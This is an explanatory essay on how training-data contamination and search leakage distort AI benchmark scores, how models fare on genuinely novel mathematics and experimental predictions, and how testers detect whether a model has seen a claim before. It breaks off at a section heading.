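Each SWE-bench Verified problem gives a model a description of a software fault and the unfixed code. The model must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. OpenAI gave two reasons for its decision, one of which raises scores while the other lowers them.

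Faulty tests make scores too low. OpenAI's audit covered the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%).

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a particular way of writing the solution. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description did not name, so a working fix that used any other name would fail. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description did not mention, and 5.1% had other faults.

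OpenAI chose the audited problems because models often failed them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the other 362. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the full set, though reports of this audit can give the impression that most of the benchmark is faulty. A model that solved every other problem and none of these 82 would score about 84%, not far above the best published score.

Models score too high on a test when the test or its answers were in their training data. To look for such exposure, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns about each problem. GPT-5 was given the official fix and tried different ways of getting the other model to reproduce what it had memorized. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and people reviewed the strongest cases.

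All three models could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number. This is strong evidence that the models had been exposed to some of the material. But OpenAI did not report how many problems were exposed or estimate how many points exposure had added.

The two faults can also interact, because a model trained on text about a project may supply an unstated detail that a test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems, about 6% of the set, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, which involved the Django software, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that this parameter was added around Django 4.1. It had apparently learned this from release notes or similar text,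 and deleting copies of the test from the training data would not have removed that text.

### When a search tool finds the answer

Testers often measure forecasting with questions whose outcomes they already know, because waiting for new events is slow. They then have to stop the model from looking up what happened. They commonly let it search the web but ask the search engine for pages from before the question opened.

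In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether search engines' date filters keep out later information. They used Google's and DuckDuckGo's filters to collect about 100 pages for each of 393 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. A language model rated how much each page revealed about events after the question opened.

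| Share of questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| gave strong evidence of the outcome or revealed it | 71% | 81% |
| directly revealed the outcome | 41% | 55% |

About a third of all the pages contained some later information, whether or not it helped with the question. El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways in which it got past the filters:

- Website owners had updated old pages. A database of missile launches dated from 2017 but included launches up to 2023.
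- Old articles had new links beside them. Next to an article from 2016 about North Korea was a summary of a missile launch in December 2023.
- Some dates were wrong. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- An omission could be informative. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which told the reader that none had begun by 2024.

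The researchers measured the effect on forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. They tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its training data ended. It scored 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with only the pages that strongly suggested or revealed the outcome. A forecaster who always gave the true outcome a 67% chance would also score about 0.108.

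The improvement in an ordinary test would probably be smaller. El Lahib and colleagues chose these 93 questions because at least one page revealed the answer to each, and they removed the clean pages that would normally appear alongside the leaking ones. They also used the same model to rate the pages and to make the forecasts, so it may have misread a page in the same way both times. Its ratings matched those of human reviewers on 76% of the 134 pages checked, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. Still, the clean pages barely improved the forecasts, so any large benefit from search on these questions would mostly have come from leakage.

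Later information turned up more often for older questions, because website owners had had longer to update their pages. Google returned pages containing it about 46% of the time for questions from 2021 and about 27% of the time for those from 2025. El Lahib and colleagues recommend using copies of web pages saved before the question opened.

### Do strong models gain less from contamination?

Contamination hardly matters for a strong model on an easy test, because the model would have solved most of the questions anyway. A model that would get 95% without help can gain at most 5 points, whereas one that would get 55% can gain up to 45.

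Experiments with the Hubble models support the reasoning. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated tests of 500 questions in which 30% had copies in the training data, and used the clean model's confidence to sort questions by difficulty. When the copied questions were easy, the score usually needed little correction, because the model would have got most of them right anyway. When they were hard, contamination turned wrong answers into right ones. Dropping those questions left an easier test, so the score on the remaining questions was still too high.

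The gain therefore depends on how hard the questions are for the model. Researchers who want to compare strong models choose tests that those models still partly fail, which leaves room for a large gain. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained about nine points on contest programming, and GPT-5.2 apparently used remembered details on at least one problem that it had little chance of solving otherwise.

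A small gain can also be misleading when scores are already high. If contamination raises a model's score from 95% to 98%, the measured error rate falls from 5% to 2%, and someone who needs to know how often the model fails would underestimate it by more than half.

Most of the engineer's questions about melting points and densities are easy for a leading model, so having her quiz in its training data would probably add little to its score of 90. If she tested it instead on a published collection of difficult corrosion problems, it might get a similar score by reproducing solutions from its training data, and she would be more likely to mistake that score for evidence of how well it can answer questions about her alloy.

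## Accuracy on claims no document could have taught

A model cannot copy an answer that nobody has published. The engineer might therefore test the model on open questions, or on experiments with unpublished results, instead of on published corrosion problems. Researchers have run both kinds of test, and models sometimes succeed. How much she can infer from a success about the model's accuracy on her alloy depends on what was new about the question.

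### Four degrees of novelty

| What is new | Example | Could a tireless reader of the training data settle it? | Unchecked claims of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wording | A child asks how hot a copper coin must get before it melts. | Yes, from one document | Facts that nobody has bothered to look up |
| The combination of known facts | Which of two metal bars, with given lengths, will be longer at 200 °C? | Yes, with a short calculation | Advice that applies general facts to one person's case |
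| The conclusion, though known facts imply it | Is a certain unproved theorem true? | In principle, but it might take years of work | Theorems, and hidden flaws in long programs |
| The evidence | Will the new alloy crack after thirty years in seawater? | No, though the reader could make an informed guess | Forecasts and the results of future experiments |

A reworded claim is still familiar, and a new combination of facts, like the sum of the three boxers' birth years, may still be documented. If the engineer only wants to know whether the other melting points the model gives are right, questions with new wording are a good enough test. She would learn little about that from a model's success with unproved theorems.

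Mathematics is the best field for studying conclusions that nobody has drawn, because a proof needs no new measurements. Experiments with unpublished results can be used to test the kind of claim in the last row of the table, which includes the alloy example.

### Open problems that somebody had solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of questions, many of them about whole numbers and networks. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website that lists each as open or solved. "Open" means only that nobody involved with the site knows of a solution.

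In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several of the open problems, and another AI system, Aristotle, translated the proofs into Lean, a language with its own proof checker. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that some of these problems already had published solutions. Problem 397 had appeared in a 2012 Chinese team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, so a search of research journals alone would have missed it.

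The proof checker could not have revealed whether the result was new, a limit of proof checking that Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research*.

GPT-5.2 Pro may have copied the earlier solution, or it may have worked out the answer itself, as the contestants in 2012 had to. Either way, its proof is no longer evidence that it can solve problems that have defeated everyone else.

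Solutions get lost partly because people in different fields describe the same idea in different words. In 2025, researchers used GPT-5 to find published solutions to problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, a collection of case studies largely from OpenAI, say the model searched for concepts rather than words. They discuss some of the work on Erdős problems under literature search and some under new results. A model that can recognise an old theorem in unfamiliar language may also have learned from that theorem in training, without anyone noticing the connection.

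Problem 728 is a better candidate for a new result. The problem is, roughly, to find how far a + b can exceed n while a! × b! still divides n! × (a + b − n)! exactly, with a and b both well below n. (Here n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.) The AI systems proved that the excess can be close to any chosen multiple of the logarithm of n, for infinitely many values of n.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how this happened. Kevin Barreto, who operated the two systems, announced a first proof on 4 January. Erdős's wording was vague, and members of the site's forum decided the proof settled only part of the problem. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro about the version they had agreed on, and Aristotle produced a formal proof on 6 January. KoishiChan, a forum member with a good record of finding earlier solutions to problems AI had supposedly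 solved, then searched the literature and found none for this one.

The method was less new than the result. Sothanaphan describes the strategy as similar to earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance, who had published a related theorem in 2015. When forum members asked Pomerance about the new proof, he replied that he should be able to get a similar result by modifying his own argument, using a lemma identical to one in the AI's proof, and he then did so. He had the advantage of knowing that a proof existed, but his note shows that a model trained on his 2015 paper could have learned much of the method from it.

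AI systems solved problems 729 and 401 a few days later, and people then noticed that modified versions of the same argument would solve both, so the three solved problems may represent one advance. Terence Tao, another mathematician, keeps a public wiki of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, but a total from any such list means little unless the list separates new ideas from resurfaced solutions and small changes to known arguments.

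### What a search that finds nothing can show

Sothanaphan concedes that a solution to problem 728 may exist somewhere, because nobody can prove that there is none. Searchers only try the places and search terms they think of. A solution they missed could be in an untranslated journal, or in a proof of a more general theorem that doesn't mention Erdős.

A failed search for a published solution is evidence that none exists, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to find one if it did exist. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a neglected problem has a published solution, and that a good searcher finds such solutions 80% of the time. If the searcher finds nothing, the chance falls to about 8% (0.06 ÷ 0.76). With a searcher who finds only half of them, it falls to about 18%.

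A famous problem is unlikely to have an overlooked solution, since many specialists would have noticed it. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which limits how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument. Many papers had tackled this conjecture, as Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note in *FrontierMath Erdős*, so an earlier disproof is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

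Liu also reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude. He released it as a Lean file of reportedly about 17 million lines. If the proof is correct, nobody is likely to find an earlier one, but it would be harder to tell how much of this one came from Claude and how much from Alpöge.

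A search of published work also cannot rule out unpublished sources. In August 2026, OpenAI published results that its Astra model, then unreleased, had produced on ten open problems, with Lean proofs for all ten. According to Liu, researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work.

### Sixty-eight conjectures under the same conditions

Announcements of solved problems rarely mention the failures, and they tend to leave out the cost and the amount of human help. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore fixed the problems and the budget in advance. From 652 open problems, Bloom chose those that seemed most difficult and interesting, and whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. This gave 68 conjectures in Lean. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture, and a program checked the proof. Each model got one attempt per conjecture,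 with $300 of computing, 72 hours, and no internet access or human guidance.

GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets and different settings, which raised its total to five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
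| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000. Of the other 63 conjectures, 56 remained open after two to five completed attempts each.

Problem 74 is about colouring networks of points joined by lines so that no two joined points share a colour. Some infinite networks need infinitely many colours. Erdős and two colleagues asked whether such a network could be close to two-colourable, meaning that two colours would be enough for any finite piece after removing a few of its lines. They suspected that such networks exist however slowly the permitted number of removed lines grows with the size of the piece. Astra disproved this by showing that if the number grows slowly enough, three colours are enough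 for the whole network.

Astra also disproved problem 1, a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. A model that only gave the answer most documents supported would probably have agreed with Erdős both times.

The variety of the proofs is further evidence against recall. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought the six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, and the four proofs of problem 126 also used three. One memorised proof would not explain this variety. However, the two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same.

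Astra could look up methods instead of relying on memory, because every model could search an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. However, a similar library had made no difference in an earlier test on other open conjectures. A new proof can also consist largely of old ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to a known method may solve even a famous problem, and that experts can need time to tell whether a proof contains a significant new idea.

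Astra's score of 3% does not estimate its accuracy on novel claims, because a failed attempt usually meant that it ran out of money without an accepted proof, not that it produced a false claim. It may sometimes have found a correct argument that it could not express in Lean. Bloom had also chosen the problems for their difficulty, from ones that people had already failed to solve.

Models did much better on the kind of lemma that comes up in everyday research. For First Proof, mathematicians contributed problems they had solved in their own work but never published or posted online. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems. Expert referees passed at least one system's proof on seven of them. A single system would presumably have passed on fewer.

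In a smaller experiment, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a paper about a standard method for finding the minimum of a function in small steps. The paper showed that a desirable property holds for step sizes up to 1 (in suitable units) and can fail above 1.75. A later version, too recent for GPT-5's training data, proved that the property holds up to 1.75. GPT-5 Pro proved it up to 1.5, two-thirds of the way from 1 to 1.75, using a different argument from the published one. Bubeck checked that it had not searched the web. He tried only this one paper, and estimated that some experts could have found the improvement in a few hours.

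Mathematics is an unusually favourable field because a proof checker can reject wrong answers. Astra could make any number of mistakes during an attempt, and only a valid proof counted. More mistakes reach readers when nobody has checked the results. Liu reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model, about half of them unverified, and that within days it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. The engineer has no checker to reject a wrong answer about her alloy.

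### Predicting results that nobody had published

An experiment's result is equally new to a model if it does not exist yet or if it exists but was not in the training data. Researchers can therefore test predictions on finished but unpublished studies, without waiting for new results.

The largest such test is *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, in which Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. In a typical experiment, some participants read one message and others read a different one, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers. The researchers described imaginary participants to GPT-4, showed it the messages and questions, and asked how each participant would respond. They calculated the effects from these simulated answers.

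In the working paper, which covered 476 effects, the predicted and real effects had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation and 0 would be none. The predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. For unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data, the correlation was 0.90. *Nature* published a revised version in July 2026, with 469 effects and over 119,000 participants. The correlation was again strong, and it remained high for studies that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training cutoff.

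GPT-4 did slightly better on the unpublished studies, but it should have done worse on them if it had been recalling published findings. This does not show that familiarity never helps, because the two groups contained different studies and some effects are easier to predict than others.

A high correlation can also hide a large error. In a commentary on the *Nature* paper, the economist Bickley points out that GPT-4 predicted effects around twice as large as the real ones. If a message raised support for a policy by three points, GPT-4 would typically have predicted about six. Doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged, so GPT-4 could rank messages well without reliably estimating the size of their effects. Human forecasters made the same kind of error, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report in the German newspaper taz.

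The ranking is enough for some decisions. A campaign that must choose one of ten messages only needs to know which will work best. But the engineer needs to know how much metal the alloy will lose, because a loss of 3 mm in thirty years may be safe when a loss of 6 mm is not.

The predictions were also less accurate in a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, some of which tested real behaviour outside surveys. GPT-4 still predicted these effects about as well as groups of experts did. Bickley adds that this kind of simulation may be least reliable for fast-moving events and for people about whom there is little text online.

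Accuracy in predicting experiments can vary widely between models. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) compared forecasts of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecasts and results was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for 119 human experts, and 0.07 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor. GPT-4's score is evidence about novel claims only if its training data did not include the results, which is easier to confirm when a study is still unpublished.

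Researchers can avoid the problem by recording the predictions before the data exist. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* describes a study in which GPT-4 predicted patterns in people's answers months before anyone filled in the questionnaire. No training document could have contained those answers, though many could have described how people answer similar questions.

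The best-known test in neuroscience is BrainBench. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) describes most scientific tests as backward-looking, because they test knowledge of accepted facts, and BrainBench as forward-looking. Each question gave two versions of a recent study's summary, one with the real result and one with an altered result, and the task was to pick the real one. The models were right 81.4% of the time and the human experts 63.4%, according to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*. Guessing would have given 50%. The 171 experts ranged from graduate students to professors and averaged about ten years of experience.

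The researchers also looked for statistical signs that the models had memorised the summaries, and found none. Such checks can miss paraphrases, such as those in a report of an earlier conference talk. A model might also reject an altered summary because it fits badly with the stated methods, even if the model couldn't have predicted the real result from those methods alone. Picking one of two results is much easier than producing the right one unprompted.

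There is less evidence from physics and chemistry, which are closer to the engineer's question. *SciPredict*, which presents 405 questions about recently published experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, describes the prediction of practical experiments as underexplored. In the collection by Bubeck and colleagues, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz reports that GPT-5 Pro correctly predicted his laboratory's unpublished finding that briefly treating immune cells with a compound that limits their use of sugar makes them better at killing cancer cells. But he chose this case for a collection about what GPT-5 can do, so it doesn't show how often such predictions fail.

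### Models trained only on old text

Another way to create claims that are novel to a model is to train it only on old text, as researchers have done with documents from before 1913 or 1930. Everything that people first learned after the cutoff is novel to such a model, however famous it is now, so a tester can use thousands of later discoveries that are easy to look up.

When a model trained on old text is tested on a later discovery, that text must not already contain the answer. Harry Brearley made his stainless steel in 1913, but metallurgists had reported by 1911 that enough chromium makes steel resist corrosion. If a model trained on text from before 1913 suggested chromium to stop steel from rusting, it might be repeating them. Old books also circulate in modern editions, and a single introduction from 1990 can reveal what happened after the book was written.

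A larger difficulty is that these models are weak. Much less text survives from before 1913 than exists on the modern web, and a model trained on so little will make mistakes even about subjects its documents cover well. If it fails to anticipate a later discovery, the cause may be generally poor reasoning rather than a limit on what a model can infer from old evidence. A fairer comparison would use a modern model of the same size, trained on the same amount of text. An unexpected success would be more informative than a failure, provided nobody could find the answer in the old documents.

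### New answers in well-documented fields

Language models can do more than recall what people have written. At least in mathematics and social science, their accuracy on novel claims is well above zero. Astra disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made as a young man, and GPT-4 predicted the results of studies that it could not have read.

The answers in these cases were new, but the models had been trained on a great deal of closely related material. Mathematicians have been publishing partial results on many of the Erdős problems for decades. The survey experiments measured how Americans react to written messages, and the web contains many examples of such reactions. Neuroscience papers resemble thousands of earlier papers in their methods and often in their findings.

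The engineer therefore can't take a model's accuracy on novel claims in mathematics or psychology and apply it to metals. Accuracy probably depends on how closely a claim resembles documented cases and how firmly those cases determine the answer. If her alloy is a common bronze with slightly more nickel, published results may provide nearly all the information required for a correct answer. They may help very little if the alloy contains an element that nobody has tested in seawater, yet the model's answer could sound just as confident.

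She could learn more by testing the model on corrosion measurements that other laboratories never published. She could ask for twenty, have the model predict each one, and compare the predictions with the measurements. She would need to choose the samples before seeing any predictions, and to include alloys as unusual as hers. Twenty results would give only a rough estimate of the model's accuracy, and few of the samples would have spent thirty years in the sea.

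## Detecting whether a model has met a claim before

Collecting unpublished measurements could take the engineer months. It would be quicker to sort the 100 statements she has already checked into familiar and unfamiliar ones, and score the model on each group. How well she can sort them depends on what the developer lets her see. A few developers publish the training text along with the model. Others let users see the probability the model gave each token. Many commercial products show only the answers.

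One of her statements is that Monel 400, a nickel–copper alloy common in marine fittings, has a density of 8.80 grams per cubic centimetre. This statement is the example for three of the methods below, and the test results given for it are imaginary.

### Searching the training text

If the training text is public, a tester can build an index of it and count how often an exact phrase occurs. Haller and colleagues did this for Dolma, the open collection of text used to train the OLMo models, using a search service called Infini-gram.

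Suppose the engineer searches an index like this for "Monel 400 has a density of 8.80" and finds nothing. The claim may still be there, because suppliers usually print densities in tables, where those words don't appear in a row. She then counts the documents that mention both the alloy and the figure, as Kandpal and colleagues did with the subjects and answers of trivia questions. She finds 240, but some match only by chance, such as a price list that offers Monel 400 bolts at $8.80 each. She reads 20 of the 240, finds that 12 give the density, and estimates that about 144 documents state the claim.

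A confirmed match is the best available evidence of exposure, though the model may not have retained the fact. A count of zero is weaker evidence that the claim was absent. Her searches would miss any documents that call the alloy N04400, its code in a standard numbering system, or give the density as 8,800 kilograms per cubic metre.

When the training text is secret, testers can search the web instead. Reddy M and Karmakar did this in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) for 513 questions from MMLU, nine from each of its 57 subjects. They entered the start of each question into a search engine and collected the short extracts from the top five results. They flagged a question if the extracts contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. This rule flagged 13.8% of the questions.

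A flag shows that a developer could have collected the text, not that any developer did. It can also be wrong if a page quotes the question and contains a short answer, such as "four", elsewhere on the page by chance. An unflagged question may still be online in a paraphrase, or on a page the search engine did not return.

### Measuring how unexpected a text is

A tester who can see token probabilities can calculate a text's perplexity:

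perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

Here *N* is the number of tokens, and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to token *i*, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means the model predicted the text about as well as someone guessing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

Suppose the sentence about Monel 400 has ten tokens, and the model gives eight of them a probability of 0.5 and the other two a probability of 0.1. The perplexity is about 2.8. When the engineer changes 8.80 to 8.90, the probability of one token falls from 0.5 to 0.005, and the perplexity rises to about 4.4. She chose 8.90 because the model could reach roughly that figure by averaging the densities of nickel and copper. If the model gives the published figure a much higher probability than this estimate, the published figure was probably in its training data.

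Without such a comparison, stock wording often makes a new claim look familiar. A model can easily predict most of "the alloy has a density of", whichever alloy the sentence is about. High perplexity doesn't prove that a claim is new to the model, because a few typing errors will raise the perplexity of a famous fact.

Some testers correct for repetitive text by compressing it with zlib, a standard program that shortens files partly by replacing repeated strings. They divide the model's average log-probability by the length of the compressed text. A high score means the model can predict a text that zlib can't shorten much, which suggests the model has learned something about the content. A low score means repetition may explain the model's success, but it does not rule out exposure. A multiplication table can score high even if the model has never seen it, because a model that can multiply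 will predict the digits well, while zlib finds few repeated strings.

### Guessing which texts were in the training data

Membership inference uses scores like these to guess whether a text was in the training data. The tester picks a threshold and guesses that the model trained on every text that scores above it. One version, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, usually the lowest 20%, because an unfamiliar text is more likely to contain a few words to which the model gives very low probability. Another version compares the model's score with that of a second model, to avoid false positives on texts that any model would predict well.

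Some tests try to detect whether a model trained on a particular text. A reliable positive result would show that the model had trained on that text or a close copy. A negative result is only weak evidence that a claim in the text is new to the model, because the model could have learned it from a different document.

Membership inference is rarely much better than guessing for models trained on very large collections of text. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on an open collection called the Pile. In most settings, the methods barely did better than chance. They give two reasons: each text has little effect on a model that processes a huge collection only once or twice, and texts inside and outside the collection can be hard to tell apart because they may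 share long passages.

*CheckMIABench* (2026) uses the same collection for a cleaner comparison. It takes a model partway through training and compares texts the model has already processed with texts it has not yet reached. Both kinds come at random from the same source, so they should not differ in any other way. Existing methods had limited success. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the texts the model had not reached, one method flagged only about 2.5% of the texts it had processed, compared with the 1% expected from guessing. That result came from a tiny model with 70 million weights, and the advantage shrank on larger models.

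*OLMo-Detect* (October 2026), a benchmark covering pre-training and later stages of training, reports a best AUC of 0.68, where random guessing would give 0.5. Curated mathematical data was much easier to detect than any other kind, possibly because developers repeat it more often or use it later in training, when copies have more effect.

### When a detector looks better than it is

Researchers have reported much higher AUCs than these. *Excess Separability* (2026) attributes such results largely to how researchers chose the texts. If all the training texts date from 2022 and all the others from 2025, a program can achieve a high AUC by looking for recent names, without consulting the model at all.

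*MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) reports another kind of false alarm. To detect when a model's share-price forecasts came from memory, the researchers ran five membership inference methods on seven small models, using 42,800 prompts about large American companies. The raw scores separated models whose training data covered a prompt's date from models whose data did not, with AUCs of up to 0.99. But some models had higher scores on every prompt, whatever its date. When the researchers adjusted for each model's usual level, the AUCs fell to between 0.49 and 0.54.

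Roy and colleagues also built a combined score based partly on each date's distance from the model's training cutoff. The distance component achieved a perfect AUC on its own because they had used the same cutoff to decide which dates counted as familiar. An earlier version of their paper claimed that filtering out suspect forecasts improved investment returns, but they have withdrawn that claim.

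Stronger methods require a lot of computation. A tester can train many reference models, some with a particular text and some without it, and check which group the target model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, note that this is hard to do for large models. They describe weaker methods that avoid training reference models as brittle, with a success rate close to chance.

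Weak evidence about single texts can add up over many texts. Suppose a tester applies a method with an AUC of 0.55 to 1,000 questions from a suspect test and 1,000 new questions written in the same way. The standard error is about 0.013, so the result is almost four standard errors above chance. The tester could be confident that the two sets differ for the model, but could not tell which questions it had met. The new questions would also have to match the suspect ones in every other respect, a condition that many published comparisons failed to meet.

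### Asking a model to fill in what is missing

An engineer who can see only a model's answers can give it the first half of a text and ask for the rest. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, tried this with GPT-4o on 10,000 descriptions of bills introduced in the United States Congress between 1973 and 2016. GPT-4o completed 344 of them word for word. It did the same for 60 of 10,000 financial headlines from 2019.

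If a model exactly reproduces the long, unusual ending of a text, that is strong evidence that it has seen the text before. Reproducing a short or predictable ending is weaker evidence, because the model could have guessed it. One bill that Ludwig and colleagues use as an example would revise the boundary of Crater Lake National Park in Oregon, and anyone who had read as far as "Crater Lake" could guess most of the rest. Failing to complete a text is even weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen it, because a model can learn from a text without memorising its wording.

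Reddy M and Karmakar hid one wrong option in multiple-choice questions, told six models which answer was correct, and asked them to supply the missing option. They counted a response as a success if at least half of its tokens matched. In a second task, they hid a long word in the question and asked for that exact word. They flagged a question if the model succeeded at either task. Across the six models, they flagged an average of 72.5% of questions.

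The researchers treat the models' success at filling in missing options and words as evidence that the models had memorized most of the questions, because random guessing would almost never succeed. But a well-informed reader wouldn't guess at random. If three of the options are 10, 20 and 40, the missing one may well be 30, and a missing word is often obvious from the rest of the question. The researchers did not run the same tasks on newly written questions, so they could not tell how often models succeed on questions they haven't seen before.

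DeepSeek-R1's results are particularly hard to interpret. It supplied a partly matching option 76.6% of the time but never an exact option or the exact missing word. Reddy M and Karmakar suggest that it had stored the content of the questions without the wording. The scoring program may instead have mishandled its long answers, which would also explain why it got only 29% of ordinary MMLU questions right when a related model, DeepSeek-V3, got 68%. A model may also fail to complete a text, or to supply a hidden option, only because it misunderstood the format.

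The order of a test's questions can show whether the whole file was in a model's training data. If the author arranged the questions arbitrarily, a model that wasn't trained on the file is no more likely to give the highest probability to that order than to any other. A tester with access to token probabilities can compute the probability of the file in its published order and in 99 random orders. If the model wasn't trained on the file, the published order would have the highest probability only 1% of the time. A tester who sees only the model's answers can show it one question and ask which of several others came next.

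False alarms usually occur when the questions are in a meaningful order, such as from easy to hard. A positive result applies to the file as a whole and does not show that the model remembers the answer to any particular question. If the result is negative, the questions could still have appeared one at a time in the training data, for example in forum posts.

### Changing the wording

A model that has memorised a question may fail when the wording changes. Testers can check for this by asking the original question, then a reworded version with the same answer, and measuring how much accuracy falls.

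The engineer could ask for the density of Monel 400 by name, and then for the density of "the alloy of about two-thirds nickel and one-third copper that takes its name from a president of the International Nickel Company". If the model answers 8.80 to the first question and 8.9 to the second, it probably recalled the first figure and estimated the second. Together with the 144 documents and the low perplexity of the published figure, this difference makes it reasonable to count the claim as familiar. But on its own, the second answer could just mean that the model did not recognise the alloy from the description.

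If the model answers 8.80 both times, its knowledge doesn't depend on the name. It may still have learned the density from documents, so a negative result is not evidence that the claim was new to the model.

Reddy M and Karmakar tested six models on 100 MMLU questions and on reworded versions of them. GPT-4o wrote two versions of each question, one a paraphrase and one that described the key subjects indirectly. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. On the indirect versions, accuracy fell by 19.8 points in both law and ethics.

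The researchers link these losses to exposure, but some questions may have become harder or less precise, which is a serious risk in law. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 8.9 points on the paraphrases it wrote. The losses also match the web searches poorly, because the humanities, which include ethics, had the lowest share of flagged questions.

In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) gradually altered programming tasks, expecting models' scores to drop suddenly on memorised tasks. For each task, they computed a model's sensitivity, which is the largest drop in its score between one level of alteration and the next. If the scores at four levels are 0.90, 0.88, 0.45 and 0.40, the sensitivity is 0.43. They used eight open models and 19 sets of tasks.

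Researchers often suspect that Defects4J (software faults) and CVEFixes (security flaws) have leaked into training data, but both sets had unexpectedly low sensitivity. It was between 0.2 and 0.4 for Defects4J and below 0.1 for CVEFixes, while other program-repair sets reached 0.5–0.8. Djiré and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned general patterns rather than memorising the tasks. That is plausible, but sensitivity could also be low because the models did badly on the original tasks and had little accuracy to lose. Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that high sensitivity can come from a gap in knowledge as well as from memorisation.

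### Telling a model to ignore what it learned later

Researchers who want a model to forecast past events fairly sometimes tell it to ignore everything after a certain date. If this worked, detection would be unnecessary. Ludwig and colleagues repeated their completion tests with this instruction.

| Exact completions by GPT-4o, out of 10,000 | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
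| Bill descriptions | 344 | 330 |
| Financial headlines | 60 | 73 |

The instruction made almost no difference for the bills. The rise for the headlines is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that GPT-4o set aside what it had memorised.

An instruction to ignore events after a certain date only gives the model more text to process. It doesn't change the weights that encode what the model learned, and the model has no dated list of facts from which it could drop the later ones. The model may be able to avoid mentioning a later event. But to answer as if it had never learned of that event, it would have to work out how thousands of articles had changed its weights, and it can't do that on request.

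In an example that Ludwig and colleagues take from Sarkar and Vafa, researchers asked Llama 2 to predict companies' risks from earnings calls held from September to November 2019. The model mentioned Covid-19 in more than a quarter of cases.

The completions show that memorised text stayed available, but not how much it helped with predictions. GPT-4o was right about whether a bill would pass the House of Representatives 91.2% of the time, and the Senate 92.5% of the time. That is slightly less often than always answering "no", which would have been right 92.6% and 94.0% of the time, because only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate.

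### Detectors that fail after further training

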